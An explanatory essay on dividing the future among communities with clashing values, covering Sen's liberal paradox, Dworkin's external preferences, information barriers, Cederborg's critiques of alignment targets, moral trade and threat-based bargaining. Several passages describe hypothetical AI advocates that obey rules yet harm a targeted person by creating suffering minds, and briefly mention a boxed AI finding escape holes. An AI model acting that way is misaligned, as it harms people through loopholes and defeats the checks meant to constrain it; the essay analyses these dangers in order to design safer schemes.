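A scheme of division could follow Nozick's order by fixing the domains first and then letting everyone choose within them. It would never face a contradiction, but its designers couldn't promise that people would prefer the result to every alternative.

### What if people can waive their rights?

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that rights should be set aside when their holders would be better off without them. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* calls these alienable rights, meaning rights people can give up. Under Gibbard's rule, you waive a right if using it would lead others to use theirs, or to act on a unanimous preference, until you ended up with something no better than what you were trying to avoid.

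Prude has the right to refuse to read the book, which would leave it unread. But if he refuses, Lewd will use his own right and read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. So Prude waives his right, "nobody" no longer beats "Prude", and Prude reads the book. Lewd keeps his right but doesn't need it, since this is his favourite outcome. The duellists would waive their right to go on duelling after the bullfights stop, because if they kept duelling, the bullfighters would start again. The bullfighters would waive their right for the same reason, so both customs would end and each community would score 0 instead of −5.

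Chang thinks this solution follows from familiar liberal principles, since liberals usually let people give up rights in exchange for something they want more. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) argues that two people may be a "pair of prize idiots" if they freely agree that the one who would rather not read the book should read it, but that their agreement isn't illiberal.

However, applying Gibbard's rule means inferring from people's preferences that they would waive a right, without asking them. An AI that knew everybody's preferences could use the rule to shut down the duels on the grounds that the duellists would have agreed, and the duellists might reasonably feel that they no longer governed themselves. It would be safer to ask them. But once the bullfights had ended, the duellists would gain 10 by breaking the agreement, so asking for consent only works if communities can make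 enforceable contracts with each other.

*The Distribution of Rights in Society* proposes several other ways to weaken rights so that they are compatible with the Pareto principle, but acknowledges that these also have deficiencies.

### Rights as permitted actions

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura argue in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992) that Sen's definition often doesn't match what people mean by a right. Pattanaik and Xu retell that paper's main example in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (2006). Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. One is a conformist who wants their shirts to match, preferably in white. If the shirts differ, he would rather wear white himself. The other is a rebel who wants their shirts to differ, preferably with himself in blue. If the shirts match, he would rather both were white.

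They dress at the same time, know nothing about each other's tastes, and each avoids the color that could lead to his own worst outcome. The conformist's worst outcome is wearing blue while the rebel wears white, so he chooses white. The rebel's worst outcome is both wearing blue, so he chooses white too. The rebel would now prefer to be in blue, and only his own shirt would have to change. By Sen's definition, if the rebel has the right to settle this pair of outcomes, society has violated that right. But he chose the white shirt himself, and nobody would have stopped him from wearing blue.

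These two people create a cycle even without the Pareto condition. Suppose each could decide the ranking of any two outcomes that differ only in his own shirt. The rebel would prefer to change his shirt whenever the two matched, and the conformist would prefer to change his whenever they differed, so every outcome would rank below another. Two communities could be in the same position if one wanted to be unlike its neighbour and the neighbour kept copying it.

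Gaertner and colleagues define rights by what people may do. They describe society as a game form, a set of rules that lists each person's possible actions and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not what anyone wants. You have a right to choose your shirt if you may put on either one. By this definition, the rebel still has his right even though he regrets how he used it.

Pattanaik and Xu question this approach. A right to practise your religion should stop your employer from sacking you for your religion, but not for being late. A list of permitted actions can't distinguish the two cases unless it also covers motives. The same problem could arise between domains. A neighbour might stop buying the duellists' steel because it has found a cheaper supplier, or to punish them for duelling. If the rules allowed only the first, the border authority would have to judge why the neighbour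 had stopped buying.

Describing rights this way doesn't help the duellists and the bullfighters either. Each community may continue its custom, each does better by continuing, and both end up at −5. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, note that these accounts of rights aren't meant to remove Sen's conflict. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, worked out which properties of a game form produce it. But Yoshihara (2005), in *Recent Development in Game Theoretic Analysis of Libertarian Rights*, reports that some game forms protect liberal rights and can still lead to an outcome that can't be improved for one person without making it worse for another.

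### Who should get which right?

Sen replied that somebody still has to decide which actions to permit, and he warned against being "too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'". Suzumura and Yoshihara illustrate the problem with a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment. If the railway company lets the smoker smoke, he does, and the non-smoker leaves. If it requires the non-smoker's permission, the non-smoker refuses and both stay in clean air. The passengers' preferences are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which rule the company chooses.

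Suppose that each of the two communities needed the other's permission to continue its custom. Each would refuse, both customs would end, and both communities would score 0. They would be better off with vetoes over each other than with control over themselves. But if each lost only 5 from the other's custom, the result would be reversed:

| What each community loses from the other's custom | Each community's score under self-rule | Each community's score if each has a veto |
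|---|---|---|
| 15 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the second row, both communities would still use their vetoes, because each would gain 5 by stopping the other's custom. Both customs would be lost, even though each community values its own custom more than it hates the other's. So self-rule works better than vetoes when people care mostly about how they themselves live, and worse when they care mostly about how others live.

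Whoever designs the scheme may not know which kind of people they are dealing with. Suzumura and Yoshihara study a society that has to choose its rules before its members reveal what they want. They prove that, under certain conditions, a democratic procedure can choose rules that are liberal and efficient whatever the members turn out to want. That is encouraging, but vetoes would still be risky in a world of many communities, because if a thousand communities all needed each other's permission, a single intolerant one could end everyone else's customs.

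### Could a scheme ignore preferences about other people's lives?

Prude and Lewd agree that Prude should read the book only because each cares about what the other reads. If society counted only what each wants to read himself, Lewd would read the book, Prude would not, and there would be no conflict. Dworkin's rule of counting personal preferences but not external ones would remove the conflict in this way.

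Chang gives Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might support this because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Excluding external preferences protects unpopular minorities. If these preferences counted, a large enough majority could outweigh everything a small group wants, even if each member of the majority disliked the group only mildly. The philosopher R.M. Hare thought such cases were too fantastic to worry about, since no actual Nazi's hatred was strong enough to outweigh what his victims suffered. Chang replies that we need only imagine more Nazis and fewer victims. In a future with trillions of people, this seems a serious danger for any small community with strange habits. Giving external preferences less weight wouldn't remove the danger, because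 a still larger majority could outweigh the minority.

But Dworkin's main objection to including external preferences, that it counts some people twice, is weak. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that leaving them out looks more like counting some people less than fully. Dworkin later explained that "double counting" only summarised his argument, which is that someone who thinks everybody's preferences matter equally can't be neutral about a Nazi's wish that the preferences of Jews should matter less. Chang points out that this argument goes too far, because it would also exclude preferences based on much more appealing theories of justice that disagree with utilitarianism.

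Ignoring preferences about other people's lives would also exclude an outsider's preference that slaves be free. Dworkin could answer that the slaves' own wish for freedom is a personal preference and counts in full, so the outsider's isn't needed. This is a good answer if the slaves' preferences are counted. But if the parties to a division are whole communities, the slaveholders may speak for everyone in their domain. The slaves' preferences would then be ignored because the slaves aren't a party to the division, and the abolitionists' because what happens to the slaves supposedly doesn't concern them. The bulls in the bullfighters' domain would be left out in the same way.

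The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower rule that excludes only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice. It would still count an abolitionist's wish to free slaves, but not a bully's wish to see his enemies suffer. However, it wouldn't resolve the conflict between the duellists and the bullfighters, who sincerely think each other's customs are wrong. It would resolve Sen's example if Lewd wants Prude to read the book out of spite, but not if he honestly believes the book would do Prude good.

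So somebody has to decide which preferences are antisocial, although the point of dividing the future was to avoid having to agree on such questions. A more precise test doesn't make this much easier. Chang discusses a proposal to exclude only preferences that deny people's equal worth. But someone can believe homosexuality is immoral without believing gay people are worth less, so the test would allow some preferences that many liberals want to exclude.

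A floor requires moral judgements too, but a ban on slavery concerns what people do, and an inspector can check whether a domain has slaves. It is much harder to check whether an outsider objects to a custom from conscience or from malice, and malicious people would soon learn to claim conscience as their motive. A scheme would probably do better to ban the worst practices everywhere and otherwise disregard what outsiders want. The abolitionists would still need a say in writing the floor, so Dworkin's rule can't apply at that stage.

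In 1976, Sen suggested a gentler solution, in which people can ask society not to count some of their own preferences. Prude might wish that Lewd wouldn't read the book but still think the choice is Lewd's. If Prude asks society to ignore this wish, there is no longer a unanimous preference to respect, so Lewd reads the book and nobody has to judge Prude's motives. But the people most willing to set such wishes aside are the ones who cause the least trouble.

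### What the theorem means for separate domains

Sen's theorem shows that the designers of a division can't guarantee every community the final say over even one of its own customs and also guarantee that the outcome won't be one everyone would swap for another. A single government for everybody would face the same problem as soon as it let people choose their own books. So the theorem is not a reason to prefer a single shared society, unless that society gives its members no rights at all.

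How often the conflict would arise depends on what people want. Sen's rule has to work for every possible set of preferences, but a real scheme needs to handle only the ones people have. If most people care more about their own customs than about their neighbours', two communities will rarely be in the position of the duellists and the bullfighters.

The theorem also covers only conflicts in which everyone would prefer the same alternative. Ending the ecologists' wilderness would please the welfarists but not the ecologists. The two groups have no unanimous preference, so the paradox doesn't arise, but the wilderness still makes the welfarists unhappy.

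## Can people be protected by keeping domains ignorant of each other?

The welfarists might be happier if they never found out about the ecologists' wilderness, and a heretic might be safer if the people who want to punish him had never heard of him. Some schemes for dividing the future therefore limit what domains can learn about each other, as well as what can cross their borders.

Roko suggests a "cosmic block", which would let you stop some or all other utopias from knowing about you. Outsiders would learn only the results of a fixed set of tests, such as whether anyone in your utopia is torturing people. Cleo Nardo would put firewalls between the layers around Earth to stop information from travelling inward, though people further out could still know about Earth.

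The firewall keeps people from learning things that might upset them, while the block hides a person from neighbours who might want to hurt them.

### Is it enough not to know?

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks whether you would plug into a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose your experiences for the next two. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. Nozick expects us to refuse, partly because we want to do things and not just feel as if we are doing them.

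In a version from 1989, he describes someone whose life feels wonderful but depends on deceptions they will never detect. The critics who praise this person's art snicker behind their back, their partner has secret affairs, and their children detest them. Few parents would want this life for a child. The deceived person enjoys being loved because they think the love is real, and they want it to be real.

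A welfarist behind a firewall could be in much the same position. Suppose she spends her life happily believing that no animal suffers anywhere, while lions on the ecologists' planets still eat gazelles. She has the experience of living in the universe she wanted without actually living in it. In the example of M and E, k was how much M lost when E filled the distant galaxies with wilderness. A firewall reduces k if M minds hearing about the suffering, but not if M minds the suffering itself.

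Nozick also imagines a "result machine", which produces in the world any result you would have produced yourself. He finds this disturbing too, because the machine would be living our lives for us. The welfarist would probably welcome it, since she wants the animals to stop suffering and may not care whether she is the one who stops it.

Two people who both complain that animals suffer in another domain can want different things. One way to tell them apart would be to ask which mistake they would rather make: believing that the animals still suffer when they have stopped, or believing that they have stopped when they still suffer. Someone who chooses the second mainly wants to feel at ease, and a barrier to information can give her that. Someone who chooses the first wants the suffering to end in a place she doesn't control, and a barrier only stops her from noticing that it continues.

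A commenter suggested to Thomas Cederborg that an AI could show realistic images of burning heretics to a man who likes watching them burn. That could work if he only wants to see it. Cederborg replied that deception doesn't fulfil the wish of a fanatic who wants heretics to be punished, because that wish isn't about the fanatic's own beliefs.

### What people say about the machine

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants refused to plug into the machine when Weijers tested Nozick's original version of the thought experiment in 2014, and 71% refused when Hindriks and Douven tested a shorter version in 2018.

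But the answers depend heavily on the situation people imagine starting in. When De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine that they were already connected to a machine, only 13% chose reality. Weijers also asked about a stranger who had spent half her life in a machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there, and 55% chose pleasure over reality for her. The usual explanation is that people tend to prefer the situation they are already in. If so, people who grew up behind a firewall might well choose to stay, but their contentment would be poor evidence that it was right to put them there.

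These studies are about what makes a life good for the person living it. Some participants refused for other reasons, such as responsibilities to others or a husband and son they couldn't ignore. The encyclopedia counts such answers as failures to follow the instructions, because Nozick asks us to assume that nobody outside needs us. But these answers matter most for cross-border preferences. A welfarist could agree that ignorance would make her life better and still refuse it, because it wouldn't help the gazelles. So even if only experiences can make a person's life go well, a barrier could improve her life without giving her what she wants.

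Keeping people ignorant fits especially badly with a scheme based on extrapolated volitions, because the AI has to work out what the welfarist would want if she knew about the wild planets. It could justify hiding them only if she would choose not to know. Some people would choose that, and a man who finds duelling disgusting and knows he can't stop it might be glad never to hear of it again.

### How to hurt someone without crossing the border

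Barriers might still help hide people from their enemies. Cederborg's main objection to Roko's scheme is that an enemy with a clever enough AI could hurt someone without going near them.

The argument starts by assuming that every rule is perfectly enforced and that each person's AI advocate perfectly represents them. Bob doesn't want to use his utopia as a weapon, but he thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics, so his advocate will try to punish Steve, a heretic.

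Roko's rules forbid torture and require created people to consent, so the advocate designs OldSteve, the person Steve would become under certain circumstances. Steve would regard OldSteve as a version of himself. OldSteve consents because he believes he has a moral duty to exist. He then suffers horribly because of how his own mind works, without anyone doing anything to him. The advocate can make many slightly different copies of him and keep them alive for a long time. Steve doesn't believe in a duty to exist, so OldSteve's consent doesn't comfort him.

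*A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (Cederborg, 2024) gives a simpler version, in which an AI may not affect anything Steve does or experiences and can't see anything inside his boundary. The AI can still create minds that Steve cares about and hurt them without ever telling him. This breaks no rule, because nothing crosses his boundary. The AI doesn't need to spy on Steve to work out which minds to create, because Bob may have known him before anyone built it.

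If Steve never finds out, it isn't obvious that anyone has hurt him. If only experiences can be good or bad for us, nobody has, although OldSteve's suffering would still be terrible. Nozick's example of the deceived artist suggests that Steve has been hurt, because something he cares about deeply is going badly without his knowledge. On either view, the barrier protects Steve's peace of mind but doesn't prevent OldSteve's suffering.

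### Would better police or better rules help?

Roko replied that this would be a problem only if the advocates were vastly more capable than the AIs that check for aggression. Roko thought a police force that could read everyone's mind, and whose only job was to prevent long-distance vendettas, would probably succeed. Cederborg answered that stronger police wouldn't help, because the police enforce the rules and Bob's advocate is obeying them. An AI that tried to prevent all bad things might step in, but Roko hadn't proposed one, and somebody would have to define what counts as bad.

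A better rule might help more. Roko's idea of testing how much of their lives created people spend miserable would probably rule out OldSteve, since the test counts misery from any source. Cederborg accepts that designers could close this loophole, but expects a cleverer AI to find others that no human would think of. With misery banned, for example, the advocate might create a cheerful OldSteve who devotes his life to everything Steve despises. Steve would hate this too, but it seems much less terrible than endless suffering. So a good floor could still make a great difference, even if it couldn't guarantee Steve's safety.

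Roko also suggested giving OldSteve the same lessons and the same chance to leave as the children in Scott Alexander's Archipelago. Cederborg replied that OldSteve doesn't lack information. His suffering comes from inside him, so leaving presumably wouldn't end it. The lessons would also weaken the barriers, because they would reveal that the other utopias exist.

The cosmic block could even make Steve's position worse. A test for torture would find none in Bob's utopia, and Steve would never learn that OldSteve existed. Even if the rules allowed Steve to pay to stop what was happening there, he wouldn't know about it.

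### Deleting Steve from Bob's memory

Roko then asked how Bob could want an OldSteve if the block had deleted Steve from his memory. The aim, Roko wrote, is that Bob's advocate "can't even know that Steve exists".

Roko immediately saw a difficulty with this. Suppose Bob forgets Steve, but there is also a woman called Eve with a personality much like Steve's. The desire to harm people like her is the same as the desire to harm Steve, so the advocate could create OldEve instead. Even an advocate that had never heard of any particular enemy might find in Bob a wish to hurt a certain kind of person, and create new people to hurt.

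Cederborg, who had thought the block would only hide what went on inside each utopia, objected that forgetting Steve wouldn't change what Bob thinks about heretics. Bob's advocate would still want to find any that existed, and it would have plenty of clues. Advocates would presumably exchange detailed information about possible companions when people consider sharing a utopia. Steve has also affected his family, friends, classmates and colleagues, some of whom would be different people if they had never met him. Once Bob's advocate found Steve, the rules would still allow it to create OldSteve.

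Thorough deletion would also damage Bob. He would have to forget every conversation he had had about Steve, including those with people he still remembers. Two old friends who had nearly stopped speaking because of Steve might no longer know why. If many people blocked each other, almost everyone's memories of their important relationships would have gaps.

An AI would then have to work out Bob's extrapolated volition from his remaining memories. The deletion would have failed if the AI could reconstruct the missing ones, but otherwise it would be guessing at Bob's wishes without knowing important parts of his life. Bob's advocate couldn't help decide what he should forget, because the AI would derive the advocate from Bob as he was after the deletion. Humans would have to write the rules for what to delete, or Roko would need a separate set of AIs to write them.

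Hiding people is still a sensible precaution against human enemies. A stalker who doesn't know where Steve lives may give up, and most people lose interest in someone they never hear about. But Cederborg's argument is about an enemy that never loses interest and is cleverer than whoever built the barrier.

### Who decides what an AI wants for you?

Cederborg compares Steve to people trying to keep a clever AI in a box. They can plug every hole they find, but the AI may find one that they can't. It would be better not to build an AI that wants to get out. Steve likewise needs a scheme in which no powerful AI wants to hurt him.

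Roko similarly said that Bob's advocate shouldn't be allowed to want anything for Steve, but hoped to achieve this by keeping the advocate ignorant. Cederborg would instead give Steve some influence over what the advocate wants. An earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, suggests a concrete rule. An AI that serves everybody would take account of a preference about Steve only if the preference shows concern for his well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI doing so.

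*A necessary Membrane formalism feature* states the idea more generally. A membrane is a formal boundary around a person that is supposed to protect them from an AI. Cederborg considers an AI that acts on its own, takes its goals from billions of people, and treats them all by the same rules. To protect a person reliably, the membrane must extend to the decision about which preferences concerning that person the AI will adopt. Otherwise the AI could adopt the goal of hurting that person without piercing the membrane.

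By 2025 Cederborg had dropped the membrane. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* instead requires that each person have meaningful influence over the adoption of preferences that refer to them. Cederborg argues that an AI can't meet this condition if it aims to do what a group wants.

In the example, Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain the kind of person who likes it, while everyone else wants him to stop being that kind of person. They all feel equally strongly, agree about everything else, and have no particular view about personal autonomy. An AI could change Dave's tastes without side effects. Doing what the group wants would mean changing him, but giving him a meaningful say over the AI's goals for him would mean leaving him alone, so no AI can do both.

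In real groups, most people do care about autonomy and would be horrified if an AI rewired a man's mind to remove a harmless habit. An AI that followed the group might therefore leave Dave alone too. Cederborg grants that the two kinds of AI will sometimes act alike, but with the one that follows the group, Dave would be relying on other people to value autonomy.

The same post describes a hypothetical AI that always picks the option that would beat every other option in a one-to-one vote. If 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% as much as possible, the AI does it. In ordinary politics, such a majority wouldn't start a civil war over something it barely cared about, but a powerful AI could let it persecute the minority without losing or risking anything.

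Cederborg thinks people overlook this danger because they assume that whatever is good for a group must be good for its members. A man who wants to become software might be happy for every cell in his body to die, and nobody would say an AI had misunderstood him because his cells died. Similarly, a group can want things that are terrible for one of its members.

One reader doubted that the first powerful AIs would work this way and expected their makers to build AIs that follow instructions instead. Cederborg replied that people might later use an instruction-following AI to build one that acts on everybody's wishes.

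### Does the condition protect Steve?

Cederborg calls the condition necessary for safety but not sufficient, and illustrates this with a fanatic called Gregg. Gregg considers most people heretics and demands that any AI hurt all heretics as much as possible. If Gregg is happy with a design, its makers should throw it out. But Gregg would also reject an AI that tortured everyone, because some of the victims wouldn't be heretics, so his disapproval doesn't show that a design is safe. Designers can use the condition on preferences in the same way, to reject plans that clearly give people no say over what an AI wants for them, even if many other plans are hard to classify.

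There would probably be a lot of those, because it is hard to say what counts as a preference about Steve. Bob wants heretics punished, whoever they are. If that counts as a preference about Steve, then so does a neighbour's wish for quieter streets, and everyone might have a say over nearly everything. If it doesn't count, Bob's advocate can still pursue Steve as one of the heretics.

Cederborg's earlier rule has gaps too. An inquisitor who wants to save Steve's soul by punishing him is concerned for Steve's well-being, at least as the inquisitor understands it. Requiring approval doesn't protect newly created minds, since the advocate designed OldSteve to approve of his own creation. Steve also couldn't have a complete veto, because if he attacked his neighbours, the border authority would have to want to stop him whether or not he approved. The phrase "meaningful influence" doesn't specify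 how much less than a veto he should get.

Roko objected that sharing influence over what a single AI wants would cause much more conflict than giving people separate places. This seems at least partly right, because Bob and Steve would now have competing claims on Bob's advocate, and Bob would have to live in a utopia built by an AI he considers unethical. But any rule that reliably protected Steve would disappoint Bob in this way.

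The condition resembles Dworkin's rule of disregarding preferences about other people's lives, except that the person concerned helps to decide which preferences to disregard. It would help slaves in a domain whose rulers claimed to speak for everyone, because each slave would have a say and an AI couldn't simply adopt the slaveholders' wishes about them. But it wouldn't stop a slaveholder from whipping a slave himself, so the slaves would still need a floor that banned slavery.

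Even if designers could define the condition well, it would cover only preferences about Steve himself. Suppose he cares deeply about how an AI treats a historical monument. The AI might treat the monument in a way that makes him wish nobody had built the AI, even if it doesn't intend to harm him. Cederborg doesn't extend Steve's protection to the monument, because other people may care about it just as much and want the opposite, and protecting everyone's wishes would then be contradictory.

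The same gap exists for OldSteve, if someone creates him for reasons that have nothing to do with Steve, and for the gazelles. The welfarists would have influence over an AI's preferences about welfarists, but not over its preferences about animals on the ecologists' planets. Cederborg's condition is meant to protect human individuals. Someone could extend it to gazelles, but a gazelle can't tell an AI which preferences it approves of, and the welfarists and the ecologists would both want to answer on its behalf.

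## Can communities bargain over what happens in each other's domains?

The welfarists can't order the ecologists to treat gazelles differently, but they may be able to pay them to do so. This would be moral trade, which *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views".

In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Neither would have changed for the other's cause alone, yet both think the deal makes the world better. Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a group that opposes gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a group that supports it. Since their gifts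 would roughly cancel out, both give the money to Oxfam instead.

People seem fairly open to such deals. Pelc (2025) finds support for moral trade even over morally fraught issues, though support varies with people's religiosity, their style of moral reasoning, and the design of the exchange.

### A restriction that leaves both sides better off

In the example based on *Stratified Utopia*, M mostly wants nearby resources and E mostly wants distant ones, but M loses k points if E fills all the distant galaxies with wilderness. Suppose k is 40, and E could instead fill its galaxies with robot animals that feel nothing, in which case M would lose no points. E would like this slightly less, so the distant galaxies would be worth 90 points to E with robot animals, compared with 100 with wilderness. The numbers are only illustrative, and Nardo's essay doesn't include this substitute.

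| | M's score | E's score |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, with wilderness in E's half of the distant galaxies | 30.5 | 50.5 |
| M takes everything nearby, E takes everything distant and fills it with wilderness | 60 | 100 |
| M takes everything nearby, E takes everything distant and uses robot animals | 100 | 90 |

If the even split is the disagreement point, both of the other deals are Pareto improvements. The Nash rule picks the deal with the largest product of gains. With wilderness, M gains 29.5 and E gains 49.5, for a product of about 1,460. With robot animals, M gains 69.5 and E gains 39.5, for a product of about 2,745, so the rule picks the robot animals. Allowing real wilderness in a tenth of the galaxies would lower the product, since M would lose 4 points and E would gain only 1.

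### Why the terms have to come first

Now suppose M and E divide everything without mentioning animals. E owns all the distant galaxies, and M asks it to switch to robots. E would lose 10 points by switching, but M owns only nearby resources, which are worth a total of 1 point to E.

M can't get even a small part of what it wants by trading. If E switched in 1% of its galaxies, E would lose 0.1 points, and M would have to give it a tenth of everything nearby to compensate. M would lose 10 points in that trade and gain only 0.4 from E's switch.

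Before the division, M had a claim to half the distant galaxies. They were worth almost nothing to M but 50 points to E, so M could have demanded a great deal for them. M could also have kept some to trade later, and would have needed only slightly more than a tenth of all the distant galaxies. If M kept 12%, E would get 88 points from filling the rest with wilderness. E would agree to switch to robot animals everywhere in return for that 12%, because its score would rise to 90.

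The better a division gives each community what it values most, the less the communities have left to offer each other if a new disagreement comes up. If M learned a thousand years later that the robot animals could feel pain after all, it would have nothing left to bargain with.

Trust is also a problem. Ord distinguishes factual trust (confidence that Paul really has stopped eating meat) from counterfactual trust (confidence that he wouldn't have stopped anyway). Whoever polices the borders could help with factual trust. Counterfactual trust is harder, because E might secretly prefer robot animals and talk about wilderness only to get a better deal. Ord thinks contract law can't prevent this, and that the problem is smallest between friends who make short agreements. But communities in different galaxies might be strangers making agreements that last billions of years. An AI that knew everyone's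 real preferences could expose the lie, but both sides would have to trust the AI.

### When everyone wants the same thing a little

Many preferences about what happens in other communities' domains are mild but widely shared. Most people might slightly prefer a universe without animal suffering, for example, but not enough to give up much of their own domain for it.

In Forethought's example, a million people who each own a galaxy face a free-rider problem. Each scores 1 if they all fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves, and 1,000 if they all build flourishing civilisations. Forethought calls the civilisations a moral public good, because people value them for moral reasons and benefit from them whether or not they helped build them. An owner who builds a civilisation alone gives up the 1 point from simulations and gains only 0.001. An owner who simulates themselves while everyone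 else builds scores 1,000.999, slightly more than the 1,000 they would get by building too.

The owners don't all have to take part. Any group of more than 1,000 would gain by agreeing to build together. In a group of 2,000, for example, each member would score 2 instead of 1. But each owner would rather the others formed the group.

They could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Nobody could then benefit without signing, but one stubborn or confused person could ruin the deal for a million. If only 90% had to sign, a refusal would do less damage, but each owner could hope that enough others would sign. An owner would gain about 899 points by signing if their signature was decisive, and lose about 1 if it was unnecessary. So signing is worthwhile only if an owner's chance of being decisive is at least about 1/900 of the chance that the contract will succeed without them.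 With a million people whose choices are hard to predict, the chance of being decisive could easily be much smaller than that.

Forethought reviewed several other voluntary schemes and found similar weaknesses in all of them, although it spent less time on schemes in which people can watch what others do over several rounds. An owner who expected an offer could also alter their own mind to stop caring about civilisations. The organisers would then have no reason to include this owner, who could keep their whole galaxy while others contributed to what the owner used to want, but if every owner did this, nobody would be left to contribute.

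Forethought therefore prefers a government that can tax people to fund what they vote for, and warns against a future of millions of independent states with nothing to make them contribute. The lack of enforced contributions is a serious objection to many schemes of division, because a border authority that only keeps the peace would leave the owners with a thousandth of what they could have had.

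Taxes also let a majority spend other people's resources on things those people dislike. Forethought's examples of bad shared projects include punishing wrongdoers too harshly and leaving huge regions of space as nature reserves. A fanatic might regard the punishment as a public good, and the ecologists would regard the reserves as one.

The owners could avoid a permanent tax by settling the matter before anyone receives a galaxy. If they reserved half of all the galaxies for civilisations and divided the rest equally, each would score 500.5. Nobody could withhold a contribution, because nobody would own anything yet. But they would have to agree on what to build, and Forethought notes that smaller groups may prefer projects of their own. A nationalist who values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as benefits to everyone would rather join a billion fellow nationalists than join all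 ten billion people.

The thousandfold gain also depends on how people respond to a bargain. Today most people give a fairly fixed share of their income to charity, even after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar than others. If galaxy owners behaved the same way, an agreement that made their contributions more effective wouldn't persuade them to contribute more.

### Why threats pay

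Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* presents trade between people with different values as the most likely way to reach a very good future, but names threats as one of the main dangers.

Suppose Alice and Bob can share 100 galaxies, each worth 1 point to its owner. If they fail to agree, they will fight and end up with only 30 each. The Nash rule gives them 50 each. Then Alice, who doesn't care about animals, commits to mistreating many of them if there is no deal. This would reduce Bob's outcome without a deal from 30 points to 10. The Nash rule now gives Alice 60 galaxies and Bob 40, since each is then 30 points better off than without a deal. Alice has gained ten galaxies without carrying out her threat.

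Other bargaining rules have the same weakness. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses a family of rules that base people's shares on a series of imagined contests. In each contest, everyone joins one of two teams, and each team tries to maximize its total score minus the other team's, so a team can do well by hurting its opponents. With only Alice and Bob, this method also gives Alice 60 and Bob 40.

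Bob could refuse to negotiate with anyone who threatens him. This would work well if Alice knew about his policy in time, but if she had already committed to carrying out the threat, the animals would suffer. Forethought points out that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried one out. It also doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, since some people profit from them.

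A more modest aim is to make failed threats less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflicts between AI systems, has a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Alice and Bob might agree to bargain exactly as before, but to replace the animals with unfeeling simulations if the talks broke down. Neither would lose bargaining power, so Alice would have little reason to object. Bob would still lose ten galaxies to the threat, but no animals would suffer if he refused to give them up. They would have to agree early, because an AI that had already committed to hurting real animals might be unable to accept the change.

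### A lottery that rewards hatred

Yudkowsky's warning about the dictator lottery concerns a method he had himself recommended for combining people's wishes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model". In this model, delegates negotiate as though a random draw would decide the outcome if they disagreed, and they can use most of their influence on the issue they care about most. According to Arbital, this would let a few animal-rights activists protect animals, since most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide everything else.

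The same feature helps people who care intensely about hurting others. Let p be the share of people who want a hell for everyone else, and let h be how many times as bad that hell is as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to an ordinary person, the lottery is worth:

(1 − p) − ph

If the haters instead take a share s of all resources and leave everyone else in peace, the outcome has a value of 1 − s for an ordinary person, assuming that value is proportional to resources. This is at least as good as the lottery if s is no more than p(1 + h).

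If 1% of people would be selfish dictators but wouldn't hurt anyone, they can claim at most 1% of everything. If they want a hell that is nine times as bad as heaven is good, they can claim 10%. In Yudkowsky's example, the hell is 100 times as bad, so the formula gives 101% and they can claim the whole future. If the hell were a million times as bad, one person in a million would be enough, or about 8,000 people today. Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that people get more power the more harm they want to do.

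Removing the lottery brings back the opposite danger, because 51% of the delegates could then do whatever they liked to the other 49%.

An AI could also add up everyone's preferences instead of having them bargain, but it would first have to put those preferences on a common scale. Cederborg considers methods that make each person's scores for different outcomes vary by the same amount overall. Suppose Bob wants one exact outcome and finds every other outcome equally terrible. His scores hardly vary overall, so the AI has to widen the gap between his favourite and the rest. With 10²⁴ possible outcomes, that gap grows to about 10¹², compared with only 2 for someone who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the other half. Bob's preference would outweigh those of eight billion such people even if they all hated his favourite outcome.

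### What if every deal has to leave everyone better off?

A natural fix is to keep the lottery but allow only Pareto improvements over a world without the AI. A hell for 99% of people wouldn't be a Pareto improvement, so nobody could threaten to create it.

Cederborg objects that this rule would forbid every possible action, including inaction. Gregg, the fanatic who considers most people heretics, might believe that any AI powerful enough to punish heretics has a duty to do so. Punishing them would make them worse off, but sparing them would make Gregg worse off by his own values, because he would rather have no AI than an unethical one in charge of the world. Even an AI that did nothing would, in his view, be neglecting its duty. The objection requires only Gregg and one heretic who doesn't want to suffer.

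One commenter replied that a fanatic might accept compensation. In the commenter's example, nine heretics and one fanatic can share twenty cakes, and the fanatic minds a heretic getting a cake exactly as much as he enjoys getting one himself. If each heretic gets one cake and the fanatic gets eleven, the split isn't very fair, but everyone gains, including the fanatic, who is better off by the equivalent of two cakes.

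Cederborg answered that some people wouldn't trade away their moral convictions for anything. The commenter still thought it fairly unlikely that such convictions would rule out every action, partly because they might not survive extrapolation. But the rule gives every human being a veto, so one person in eight billion whose convictions do survive could be enough to block every action. Cederborg seems right that designers shouldn't rely on it.

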